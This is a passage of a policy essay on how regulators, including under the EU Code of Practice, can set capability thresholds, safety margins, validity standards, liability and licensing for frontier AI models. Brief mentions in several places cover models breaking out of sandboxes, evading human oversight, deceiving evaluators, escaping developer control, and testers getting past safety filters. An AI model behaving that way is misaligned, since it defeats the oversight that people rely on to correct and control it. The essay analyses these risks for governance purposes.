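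Anthropic has been less cautious about its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. In June 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, it also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic had given positive reasons for placing Mythos Preview below it, including that model's weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning. But under the rule Anthropic applied in 2025, an unclear result would have been a reason to move a model to the higher tier.

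Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, still lists capability thresholds but does not specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. It separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents, so the policy does not show whether the company meets the Code's rule that tiers must be measurable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed with Anthropic that its November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2, was below the threshold for novel weapons, but he wanted to know what score would have put it above.

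OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had frameworks as of November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic's policy is especially relevant to the Code because, by Anthropic's account, the frameworks the Code requires build on that policy.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much a safety margin can matter. The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if much of the doubling plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, recounts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. Raising that figure by less than 2% would bring it to 2, so with almost any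 safety margin the estimate would have met the speed part of the threshold. Whether much of the acceleration came from AI doing the research was a separate question, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

The policy also allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. On 10 November it announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. A forecast can allow for later gains, like the 8 points in the invented example, but outsiders cannot check this one because Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence for it.

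Supporters of margins can argue that too much caution usually does less harm than too little. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes caught harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and a weaker model answered instead. Safeguards can also become less disruptive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust. These are the company's own figures, and a biologist whose work the filters regularly block would be affected far more than the average user.

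### How anyone could know the right margin

An obvious objection is that choosing how many points to add as a margin requires knowing how close a model is to a dangerous capability, which nobody knows.

Anthropic's experience supports the objection. Its first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer to leave room for a model to grow in scale before it reached a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step, though the company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic dropped the number because, according to its changelog, the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise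 buffer".

One reply is that a margin requires only a record of past errors. A provider can retest last year's models with this year's methods and see how far the scores rise, which is how the invented provider arrived at 10 points. It needs to know how much its testers tend to miss, but not why. This works as long as new models resemble old ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. A record of small errors would be a poor basis for predicting either.

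Another reply is that a provider that cannot work out a margin should assume the worst. The Code endorses the precautionary principle for risks that cannot be fully assessed from the available scientific data, and Anthropic followed it in its decision on Opus 4. The provider then has to rely on its safeguards, and Appendix 3 requires it to test them under attack, in more depth the more its decision depends on them. Testing safeguards is probably easier than working out a margin, because a filter has a defined job and a company can pay outsiders to try to get past it, as Anthropic did in 2025. They and other testers found a few potentially effective ways through, which Anthropic then fixed.

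Precaution is harder when no adequate safeguard exists, because the provider has to hold the model back. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic originally committed to pause in that situation. The company dropped the automatic pause in February 2026. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports two of its reasons: biological tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one, and strict commitments could have put it at a disadvantage if competitors carried on. The Code's rule on proceeding has no exception for competition, so a signatory that cannot show its risks are acceptable has to stop, even if the evidence is uncertain.

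A safety margin does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. Adding 18 points to a model's score on a network-security quiz would not show whether the model could help someone break into a hospital's network. Choosing a margin would first require evidence that models with higher quiz scores are more useful to attackers.

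## The case for settling what is measured first

Measurement theorists demand that, for any test, whether of a schoolchild or a language model, someone show what attribute the score reflects before it can have any legal effect. Until then, a regulator who reads that a model scored 34% on a set of hacking tasks knows little more than that it completed 34% of those tasks. The theorists' methods come from psychology, where people have argued for seventy years about what tests of intelligence, anxiety and personality measure.

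### From psychological tests to AI

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Testers could already compare scores with an outcome that everyone accepted, such as later job performance, or show that the questions were a fair sample of a defined body of material. Neither method works for an attribute like anxiety, because there is no accepted outcome to compare scores with and no complete list of anxious behaviour to sample from. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explained what to do in such cases.

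They imagined a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

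Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. People who accept different networks cannot validate a test for each other. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not.

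They also thought it was a mistake to call a test simply valid or invalid, and they showed how to estimate limits on how valid it is. Suppose researchers define creativity as something independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires creativity, at least 0.60², or 36%, of that variation probably reflects creativity. The estimated share due to creativity is therefore between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

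Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, and to any action based on it, rather than to the test. On this view, a regulator could not approve a benchmark once for every provider and every purpose. Messick wrote that an interpretation can fail because the test leaves out part of the attribute, or because its scores depend on something else, as when a history exam is so hard to read that it penalises poor readers. The network-security quiz probably has both faults as a measure of hacking ability.

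In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these ideas to computing. One of their examples is software that US healthcare organisations used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The software forecast how much each patient's care would cost and used that cost as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with similar needs, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. The forecasts of cost may have been good, but Jacobs and Wallach argue that developers could have anticipated some harms of this kind if they had distinguished the construct, need, from what they measured, cost.

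### From a broad concept to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the approach to generative AI. They distinguish four levels, adapted from a framework in political science. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, precise enough to connect the term to things people can observe. The measurement instrument is the set of procedures that produces a score, such as instructions for human raters and a rule for adding up their answers. The last level is the scores.

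Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To narrow this to a definition, researchers choose particular groups and look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark such text, such as comparing people to animals or diseases. They define the score as the number of times these patterns occur. They wait until the score is defined before choosing who will count the patterns and writing instructions for the counters.

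According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. For example, two well-known tests of mathematical reasoning, MATH and FrontierMath, start from different ideas of it. MATH is about solving problems, and FrontierMath is about what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A law that required a test of "mathematical reasoning" would let the provider choose between them. The problem seems to be common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or none.

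A separate definition also lets more people take part. Policymakers, users and members of the groups concerned can argue about what counts as demeaning, but few of them could find the same choices in a scoring program.

Testers then need several kinds of evidence that the scores measure what they are supposed to measure, including evidence of coverage. A disabled person might point out that the list of patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", which is a fault in the definition. An audit might instead find that the scoring program omits one pattern from the total, which is a fault in the instrument and can be fixed without changing the definition.

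Scores should also agree with other measures of the same thing that have already been validated. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, which counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

A test's scores should not correlate with things unrelated to what it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite research that found that results on mathematical reasoning tests correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Reasoning ability should not depend on that frequency, so the tests may also have been measuring memory.

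Finally, scores should predict related outcomes outside the test. Mukundan and colleagues cite a field experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics, some with help from GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chat interface did better than the control group during practice but worse once they had to work without it, so their practice scores were a misleading measure of learning.

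An outside assessor can check little of this from an average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore proposes that developers publish each test question with the model's answer and its score, where law and ethics allow. The research team has collected more than 10.7 million such answers from 444 models, so the format is at least workable.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

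Harmful manipulation is one of the four mandatory risks in the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. The European Commission describes it there as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Providers need measurable capability tiers for all four risks.

In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the Commission's description is still close to a background concept. Before measuring the capability, a provider has to decide what counts as distortion. Suppose one chatbot persuades 80 out of 1,000 voters to support a pension reform by giving them accurate figures, and another persuades just as many with invented figures. Most people would call only the second chatbot manipulative. A chatbot that gives accurate figures but leaves out the inconvenient ones is harder to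 classify. The Chapter does not settle the question, because it lists both persuasion and deception as means of distortion.

The description also includes "significantly enhancing" the capabilities for such influence, but it gives no baseline. Suppose 40% of people who read nothing support the reform, as do 46% of those who read a campaigner's leaflet and 48% of those who talk to the chatbot. A provider could honestly report the chatbot's effect as 8 percentage points, compared with reading nothing, or as 2, compared with reading the leaflet.

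Persuasion also varies in scale. Changing the minds of 2% of ten million voters affects 200,000 people, while talking a finance minister out of a bank rescue directly affects one person's decision. The Chapter covers both, but they may require different abilities. A model that writes good short messages to strangers might be poor at a long correspondence with a suspicious official.

A provider can settle these questions for itself. It might define the capability as how much better the model is than a skilled human writer, given the same instructions, at getting adults to accept certain false statements during a ten-minute text conversation. It could measure this with a randomised trial and a questionnaire a week later. If 24% of the people who talked to the model accepted the statements, compared with 20% of those who talked to the writer, the score would be 4 percentage points.

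This definition is precise enough to test, but the evidence for it would be patchy. Its coverage is narrow because it leaves out selective truth, personalised targeting and powerful officials. To check agreement, the provider would need another, already validated measure of manipulation. It would also have to decide whether speed is part of the capability or distorts the score, since a model can produce far more text in ten minutes than a person can. Prediction is the hardest to check because no provider could ethically expose real voters to a campaign of lies to see whether models with higher scores did more damage.

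Another provider might measure changes of opinion instead of belief in false statements. Both providers could have measurable tiers, and the same model could be above the threshold at one company and below it at the other. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one about aggressiveness, but here a decision about release depends on it.

The Commission could reply that the description is meant to make providers look for a risk, and that providers must justify their tiers to the AI Office, which can object to a poor definition. That is reasonable, but to judge the definition, the AI Office needs its own view of what manipulation is. And since a risk estimate can be a single word, the concept can still be vague in the final report.

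Other capabilities in the Code need less of this work. Anyone can see whether a simulated break-in succeeded. If a provider claims only that its model can or cannot break into networks of a specified type, the result needs little interpretation. Construct validation becomes necessary when the provider treats the result as a measure of something broader, such as the model's usefulness to criminals.

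### Explanations that fit the same data

Mukundan and colleagues argue that a trial often cannot resolve these doubts, however large it is, because different hidden explanations may predict exactly the same observations. In one of their examples, a health authority records 1,000 cases in an epidemic. There may have been 10,000 infections, of which it detected 10%, or 2,000, of which it detected 50%. The authority could not tell which by counting the recorded cases more carefully.

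They state the argument in general form. Let *o* be anything the testers can observe and *z* the hidden attribute. The probability of each observation is p(o), and q(z | o) is the probability that some proposed explanation gives to each value of the hidden attribute once the observation is known. Multiplying the two gives the explanation's complete account of what is seen and unseen:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

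For any observation, the probabilities q(z | o) add up to 1, so adding up p(o, z) over all values of *z* gives p(o), whatever q is. Every explanation of this form therefore fits the observations perfectly. If the hidden attribute has at least two possible values and nothing restricts q, there are infinitely many such explanations, and the data give no basis for choosing among them.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people change their minds after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may have misled 180 of them and given the other 20 good reasons, or misled 20 and given 180 good reasons. Both explanations are consistent with the result. A trial with a million people would measure the 20% rate very precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Randomisation would help to show that the conversations caused the changes, but not that the changes were manipulation.

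The testers could gather new evidence by correcting the chatbot's false statements afterwards and counting how many people return to their earlier opinion. This would separate the explanations if misled people usually change back and well-informed people do not. The testers would have to justify that assumption, because some people keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false.

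The formula applies to every hidden attribute, including the temperature of a room, so it does not show that the capabilities of AI systems are unusually hard to measure. To measure any such attribute, testers must be able to defend the assumptions that rule out rival explanations. Physicists can do this for temperature, but it would be much harder for manipulation. The argument does not apply to plain forecasts, since a provider may be able to predict how many people will change their minds without knowing why.

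Regulators can sometimes act without choosing between the explanations. Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether a proposed action would be justified under every remaining explanation. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chatbot misled between 20 and 180 of the 1,000 people. A regulator whose limit is 10 people should restrict the chatbot wherever the true number falls in that range, but one whose limit is 100 needs more evidence to decide.

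### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues want to build this reasoning into regulation through a document they call a Validity Case. In it, an institution sets out each claim it wants to rely on, what the claim means, the evidence for it, and the assumptions that rule out other explanations. The document also states what use the evidence permits, how people can challenge a decision, and which changes, such as a new model or a new group of users, would require new evidence. The provider supplies evidence about the system, and the organisation using the system has to show that the evidence applies in its own setting. A designated assessor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

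The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The examples here are invented.

| Finding | Consequence | Example from a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "High scorers have the right attitude", with no account of what that is |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on it | "Low scorers will leave within a year", tested only on people the company hired |
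| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | Forecasts that hold up for warehouse applicants at one site |
| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend its use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | Low scorers turn out to stay as long as everyone else |

Mukundan and colleagues discuss the employer who forecasts how long applicants would stay, and find three claims behind a plan for automatic rejection: that the applicant is likely to leave, that she lacks diligence, and that rejecting people like her improves recruitment. The assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence, including from its guidance to managers and its recorded reasons for decisions. The employer could not reject applicants automatically until it had evidence about the people who actually apply and about the effects of the policy. It might still find a narrower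 use for the forecast, but it would have to justify that use separately.

The burden of proof is on the institution. Mukundan and colleagues derive this from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which the Supreme Court of India recognised privacy as a fundamental right and linked it to dignity and autonomy. They argue that an employer that uses a claim about someone's character to justify rejecting her should have to support the claim. Otherwise she would have to disprove it, and she may have no way to do so.

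That argument concerns decisions about individuals. A provider's claim that its model is poor at manipulation is not about any particular person, so the constitutional reasoning does not apply directly. An assessor could still use the four findings. Mukundan and colleagues think regulators could make the Validity Case part of conformity assessment. They accept that it needs testing, because nobody knows yet whether assessors would agree or whether it would lead to better decisions.

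### Whether the standard would halt regulation

Psychologists have worked on some constructs for decades and still disagree about them. If regulators had to wait for an agreed measure of manipulation, providers could release many generations of models in the meantime. Requiring scores to be validated first might even help a provider whose model does badly, because the provider could dismiss an alarming result as unvalidated, just as a regulator could dismiss a reassuring one.

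The theorists allow people to use a measure before they finish validating it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people first measured by touch. Mercury columns were useful at first because they roughly agreed with touch. They then proved more consistent, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why they worked. By then, touch no longer mattered much as a standard. Messick likewise accepted doing without evidence that is impossible to get, as long as there is a compelling argument that the rest is enough.

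Regulators could start with a rough measure of manipulation and improve it, as physicists did with temperature. But measures of temperature converged, whereas research on manipulation might uncover several largely unrelated abilities, each of which would need its own tiers.

The worry about alarming results depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the Code, the provider has to show that its risks are acceptable, so a regulator can object to a weak test without proving that the model manipulates people. If the law instead allowed every release unless the regulator proved a danger, a strict standard of validity would favour the provider.

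Mukundan and colleagues answer that uncertainty should limit how people use a result but need not rule out every use. After the hypothetical trial, an assessor could report that the model got 4 percentage points more participants to accept false statements in ten-minute conversations than a human writer did, but not that its capability for manipulation is low. Regulators could also authorise controlled trials of a system, with safeguards, while refusing to let anyone base disputed decisions on its output.

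Nobody has a rule for how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues want a higher standard when the stakes are high, but concede that there is no definitive answer to what counts as sufficiently valid. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal threshold for accuracy. Regulators would therefore keep much discretion, and would often have to use it on questions the narrow claim does not cover. For example, a trial of ten-minute conversations would give a regulator little help in deciding whether to let people talk to the model for months, in many languages and about their private troubles.

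## The case against letting pre-market tests decide

A regulator who has to judge months of private conversation from a ten-minute trial can let people use the model, watch what happens, and make sure that someone pays for any damage and that society can recover from it. Or she can keep the model off the market until its developer proves it safe. Supporters of both responses agree that tests before release cannot settle whether the model is safe, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime.

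### Harm that depends on more than the model

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case a regulator who blocks one model may only send an attacker to another. They want a broad set of defences, of which making models behave as intended is just one. They consider resilience the most neglected defence and think it should become central.

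The article announces a new research organisation and states these views more than it argues for them. Two of its authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, had already set out the reasoning in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), using the example of phishing emails. Such an email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attachment. The harm comes from the malicious attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

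They make a similar point about disinformation. Research they cite found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did, so a model that never wrote a falsehood could still help a propagandist.

Applied to regulation, the argument is roughly this:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends largely on who uses it, for what, and what defences they meet.
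2. Testers cannot observe most of this before release.
3. After release, providers, regulators and likely victims can observe much of it and change some of it.
4. Regulators should therefore concentrate on what happens after release, and should not treat a test result as showing that a model is safe.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, whereas work on the most advanced models usually looks beyond any one application.

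The argument is most convincing for misuse that looks like ordinary use. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents and bias. They applied it to biological weapons, reasoning that the information was already online and the hard part was the laboratory work. That example is weaker now that Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to give novices significant help, although novices would still need a laboratory and materials. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts several of its points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model.

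Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing models, but to help defenders prepare. They want testers to find out what attackers can newly do, such as automating a whole attack from the first phishing email to hiding the traces. They see no point in asking whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look for such attacks. A developer that discovered one it could not prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

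### Monitoring, liability and resilience

Suppose a model receives a million requests for emails, 100 of them for phishing. A filter that recognises 90% of the phishing requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 90 phishing emails and 9,999 harmless ones. Someone who reviews an account later may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes evidence of the attack itself. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to detect misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. California, New York and Illinois have since required developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a host cannot monitor someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

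Liability could give companies a reason to prevent harms that no regulator thought of. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle that responsibility should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. Suppose a host could prevent €5 million of fraud by spending €1 million on monitoring, while the victims would have to spend €20 million on staff training. Under the principle, the host should pay for fraud it fails to prevent. In practice these figures are hard to establish, and the two researchers concede that there is no good understanding of how to allocate liability for misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary, describes one attempt by the policy writer Dean Ball, which would create a market of private standard-setting organisations licensed by the US government.

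RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and argues that it should be the central goal of AI policy. Resilience to phishing could mean better email scanners, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. The blog post *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of a city that knows how to restart its own electricity supply after an attack on the power grid.

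Resilience can be as poorly defined as the capabilities regulators struggle to test. ITPro asked more than 50 experts to define AI resilience for its article *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, and they could not fully agree. A regulator could avoid some of this difficulty by setting narrower targets, such as a limit on how many hours a hospital may take to restore its records.

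Society is also not yet well prepared. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the cost of defences outside the model falls largely on people who had no part in building it.

### Duties on the company

Regulators could also rely less on tests of individual models by regulating the companies that build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from the difficulty of deciding which models a law should cover. Many proposals use the amount of computing power used in training. In 2024, however, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasoned before answering and beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. It was probably well below the threshold in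 a Californian bill of that year, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to naming dangerous capabilities directly in law because researchers still disagree about what these are and how to measure them. Such a law would also give companies a reason not to investigate their own models, since a worrying discovery would bring new duties.

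They would therefore use spending to determine which developers the law covers. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one. A company might try to avoid the law by splitting $1.2 billion in spending among three subsidiaries, but courts already have ways of treating related companies as one.

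A covered company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the models it is training, storing or selling, and on how it looked for them. Its duties could also cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as a spy stealing the design of a new training method or an employee sabotaging safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one can act independently and the other contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen.

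Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe financial product risky, whereas a drugmaker's later actions rarely make a medicine that has left the factory more dangerous. A widely used AI system constantly faces new attacks, so they think its safety depends on what the company continues to do after release.

Under their proposal, the law can apply before anyone measures a capability, but the company must still measure it to write its report. They admit this, and they have no good way to handle dangerous models from companies that spend less than the threshold.

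Duties on companies are also weak if the companies write them. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An article in Lawfare describes an alternative under consideration in the US government, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every developer of the most advanced models. A public agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

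### Harms that nobody can undo

Monitoring and liability both take effect only after harm has begun. In *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (Common Dreams, 2026), the economist Jeffrey Sachs objects that compensation depends on someone being able to pay for the damage afterwards, which is impossible after a catastrophe.

Limited liability makes the problem worse, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth €50 billion releases a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only €50 million. It would therefore lose money by spending €200 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain €800 million.

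Withdrawing a system can also cause harm once users depend on it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, discuss how Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and later ChatGPT. They think the authority was right, but many users had come to depend on the systems and suffered emotional distress. By then, either blocking the systems or leaving them available would have hurt someone.

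Supporters of monitoring can reply that resilience can be built before anyone is harmed, as when a city protects its power grid before an attack. They also doubt that strict controls would be safer overall. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

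The reply works where defences exist or someone can build them in time. Otherwise, it depends on early warning. If a pre-release test shows that a model enables a new kind of attack, defenders may need months to prepare, and the warning is of little use unless someone can delay the release. In those cases, the test result would have to affect the release decision.

### A burden of proof on the developer

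Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, proposed that the law should presume high-risk AI models unlawful until their developers justify them. They and others who want to put the burden of proof on developers make an argument with four steps:

1. Some harms from AI are too serious for compensation to put right.
2. Regulators who act afterwards often lack the time, staff and information to prevent them.
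3. Tests can find dangers, but a test that finds none does not prove that there are none.
4. A high-risk system should therefore stay off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe enough.

In their 2023 article, Malgieri and Pasquale propose a licence based on this idea. A provider would have to show that its system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its use and open to correction. The scheme could begin with the largest companies' most troubling practices, and might apply once a system affects more than a million people. The AI Act often lets providers assess themselves, but Malgieri and Pasquale want a public authority to decide, and the public to see at least a summary of the provider's justification. They would keep lawsuits and audits alongside the licence.

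Similar ideas for general-purpose models had support from inside the industry. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, chief executive of RAND, both told the US Senate they favoured licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considers requiring a licence to develop a model as well as to release it, because thieves may steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first.

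*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) bases its standard of proof on industries such as nuclear power, where the designers of a US reactor must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. Regulators would set a limit for each risk, and an AI developer would have to show that its activities stay below it. For a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the paper's illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000. The developer could submit evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company, such as its security practices.

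Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also want developers to bear the burden of proof above some level of risk or capability, and argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot meet it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper proposes a mathematical guarantee with three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

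Suppose an AI system controls a boiler. The world model would describe how pressure responds to each valve, and the specification would set a maximum pressure. The verifier would have to prove that no command from the system can push the pressure above that maximum. An inspector could check the proof without understanding the AI. But if the world model didn't account for a valve that sometimes sticks, the boiler could burst even though the proof was correct.

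The Code of Practice's recital on the precautionary principle gives this side some support. But the European Commission concludes there only that providers should consider trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. The recital does not require a model to stay off the market whenever its risks are uncertain. The Code's rule on when a provider may proceed, which includes a safety margin, is stricter.

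### Whether the proof needs the same measurements

A developer that has to prove a risk is below 1 in 100,000 will probably get much of its evidence from tests. Wasil and colleagues accept capability evaluations and simulated attacks as part of the developer's case. Critics can ask why these tests should count as proof there if they are too weak to justify a release.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way of combining evidence that illustrates the problem. Suppose a developer places two filters between a model and its users, and each misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests in tests. If the filters fail independently, 1 dangerous request in a million will get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 1 in 1,000 will. The developer therefore needs evidence that the failures are independent, as well as tests of each filter's error rate.

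Supporters can reply that they object only to treating tests as sufficient proof, and that other evidence can make up for what tests miss. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking whether developers can predict a model's behaviour in new situations, or can tell a deceptive model from an honest one by their internal workings when both give identical answers. When they wrote in 2024, however, research on models' internal workings could not yet add much to a case for safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still hard to build. It also notes that guarantees can cover only some modules of a system, which may be more practical for a boiler controller than for a chatbot.

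A bolder reply is that a burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can measure the risk. If the developer cannot prove that its model is safe, the model stays off the market. This rule is consistent, but it could keep out nearly every general-purpose model, including many that would have done no serious harm. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems need a licence, and deciding by capability would bring back the measurement problem. They could instead use Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold, which could be paired with anything from simple disclosure to oversight as strict as that of nuclear plants.

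Even then, developers need to know what would count as proof. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026) describes a US review that gives the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. She considers this reasonable in principle, but the government had published no criteria for the review and planned to keep the framework secret. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly blocks releases based on unspecified criteria. Without knowing the criteria, developers cannot tell which evidence would change a decision, and outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

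Anthropic has proposed almost the opposite of licensing. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, in The News, reports that the US government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A model could therefore go on sale under this draft even if the evidence about it were inconclusive, whereas Malgieri and Pasquale would refuse it a licence.

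## Do current tests measure the capabilities the law names?

A licensing authority would need to know what a developer's tests measure, and so would a provider that checks its own hiring tool. The AI Act names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems but does not specify how to measure them. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Code of Practice lists thirteen capabilities, from offensive hacking to evading human oversight, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate (present falsehoods as fact). Developers usually publish evidence about these properties in the form of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

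### How benchmark designers define their targets

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out those on other subjects, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read these and kept the ones that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each remaining paper, one expert recorded what the designers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

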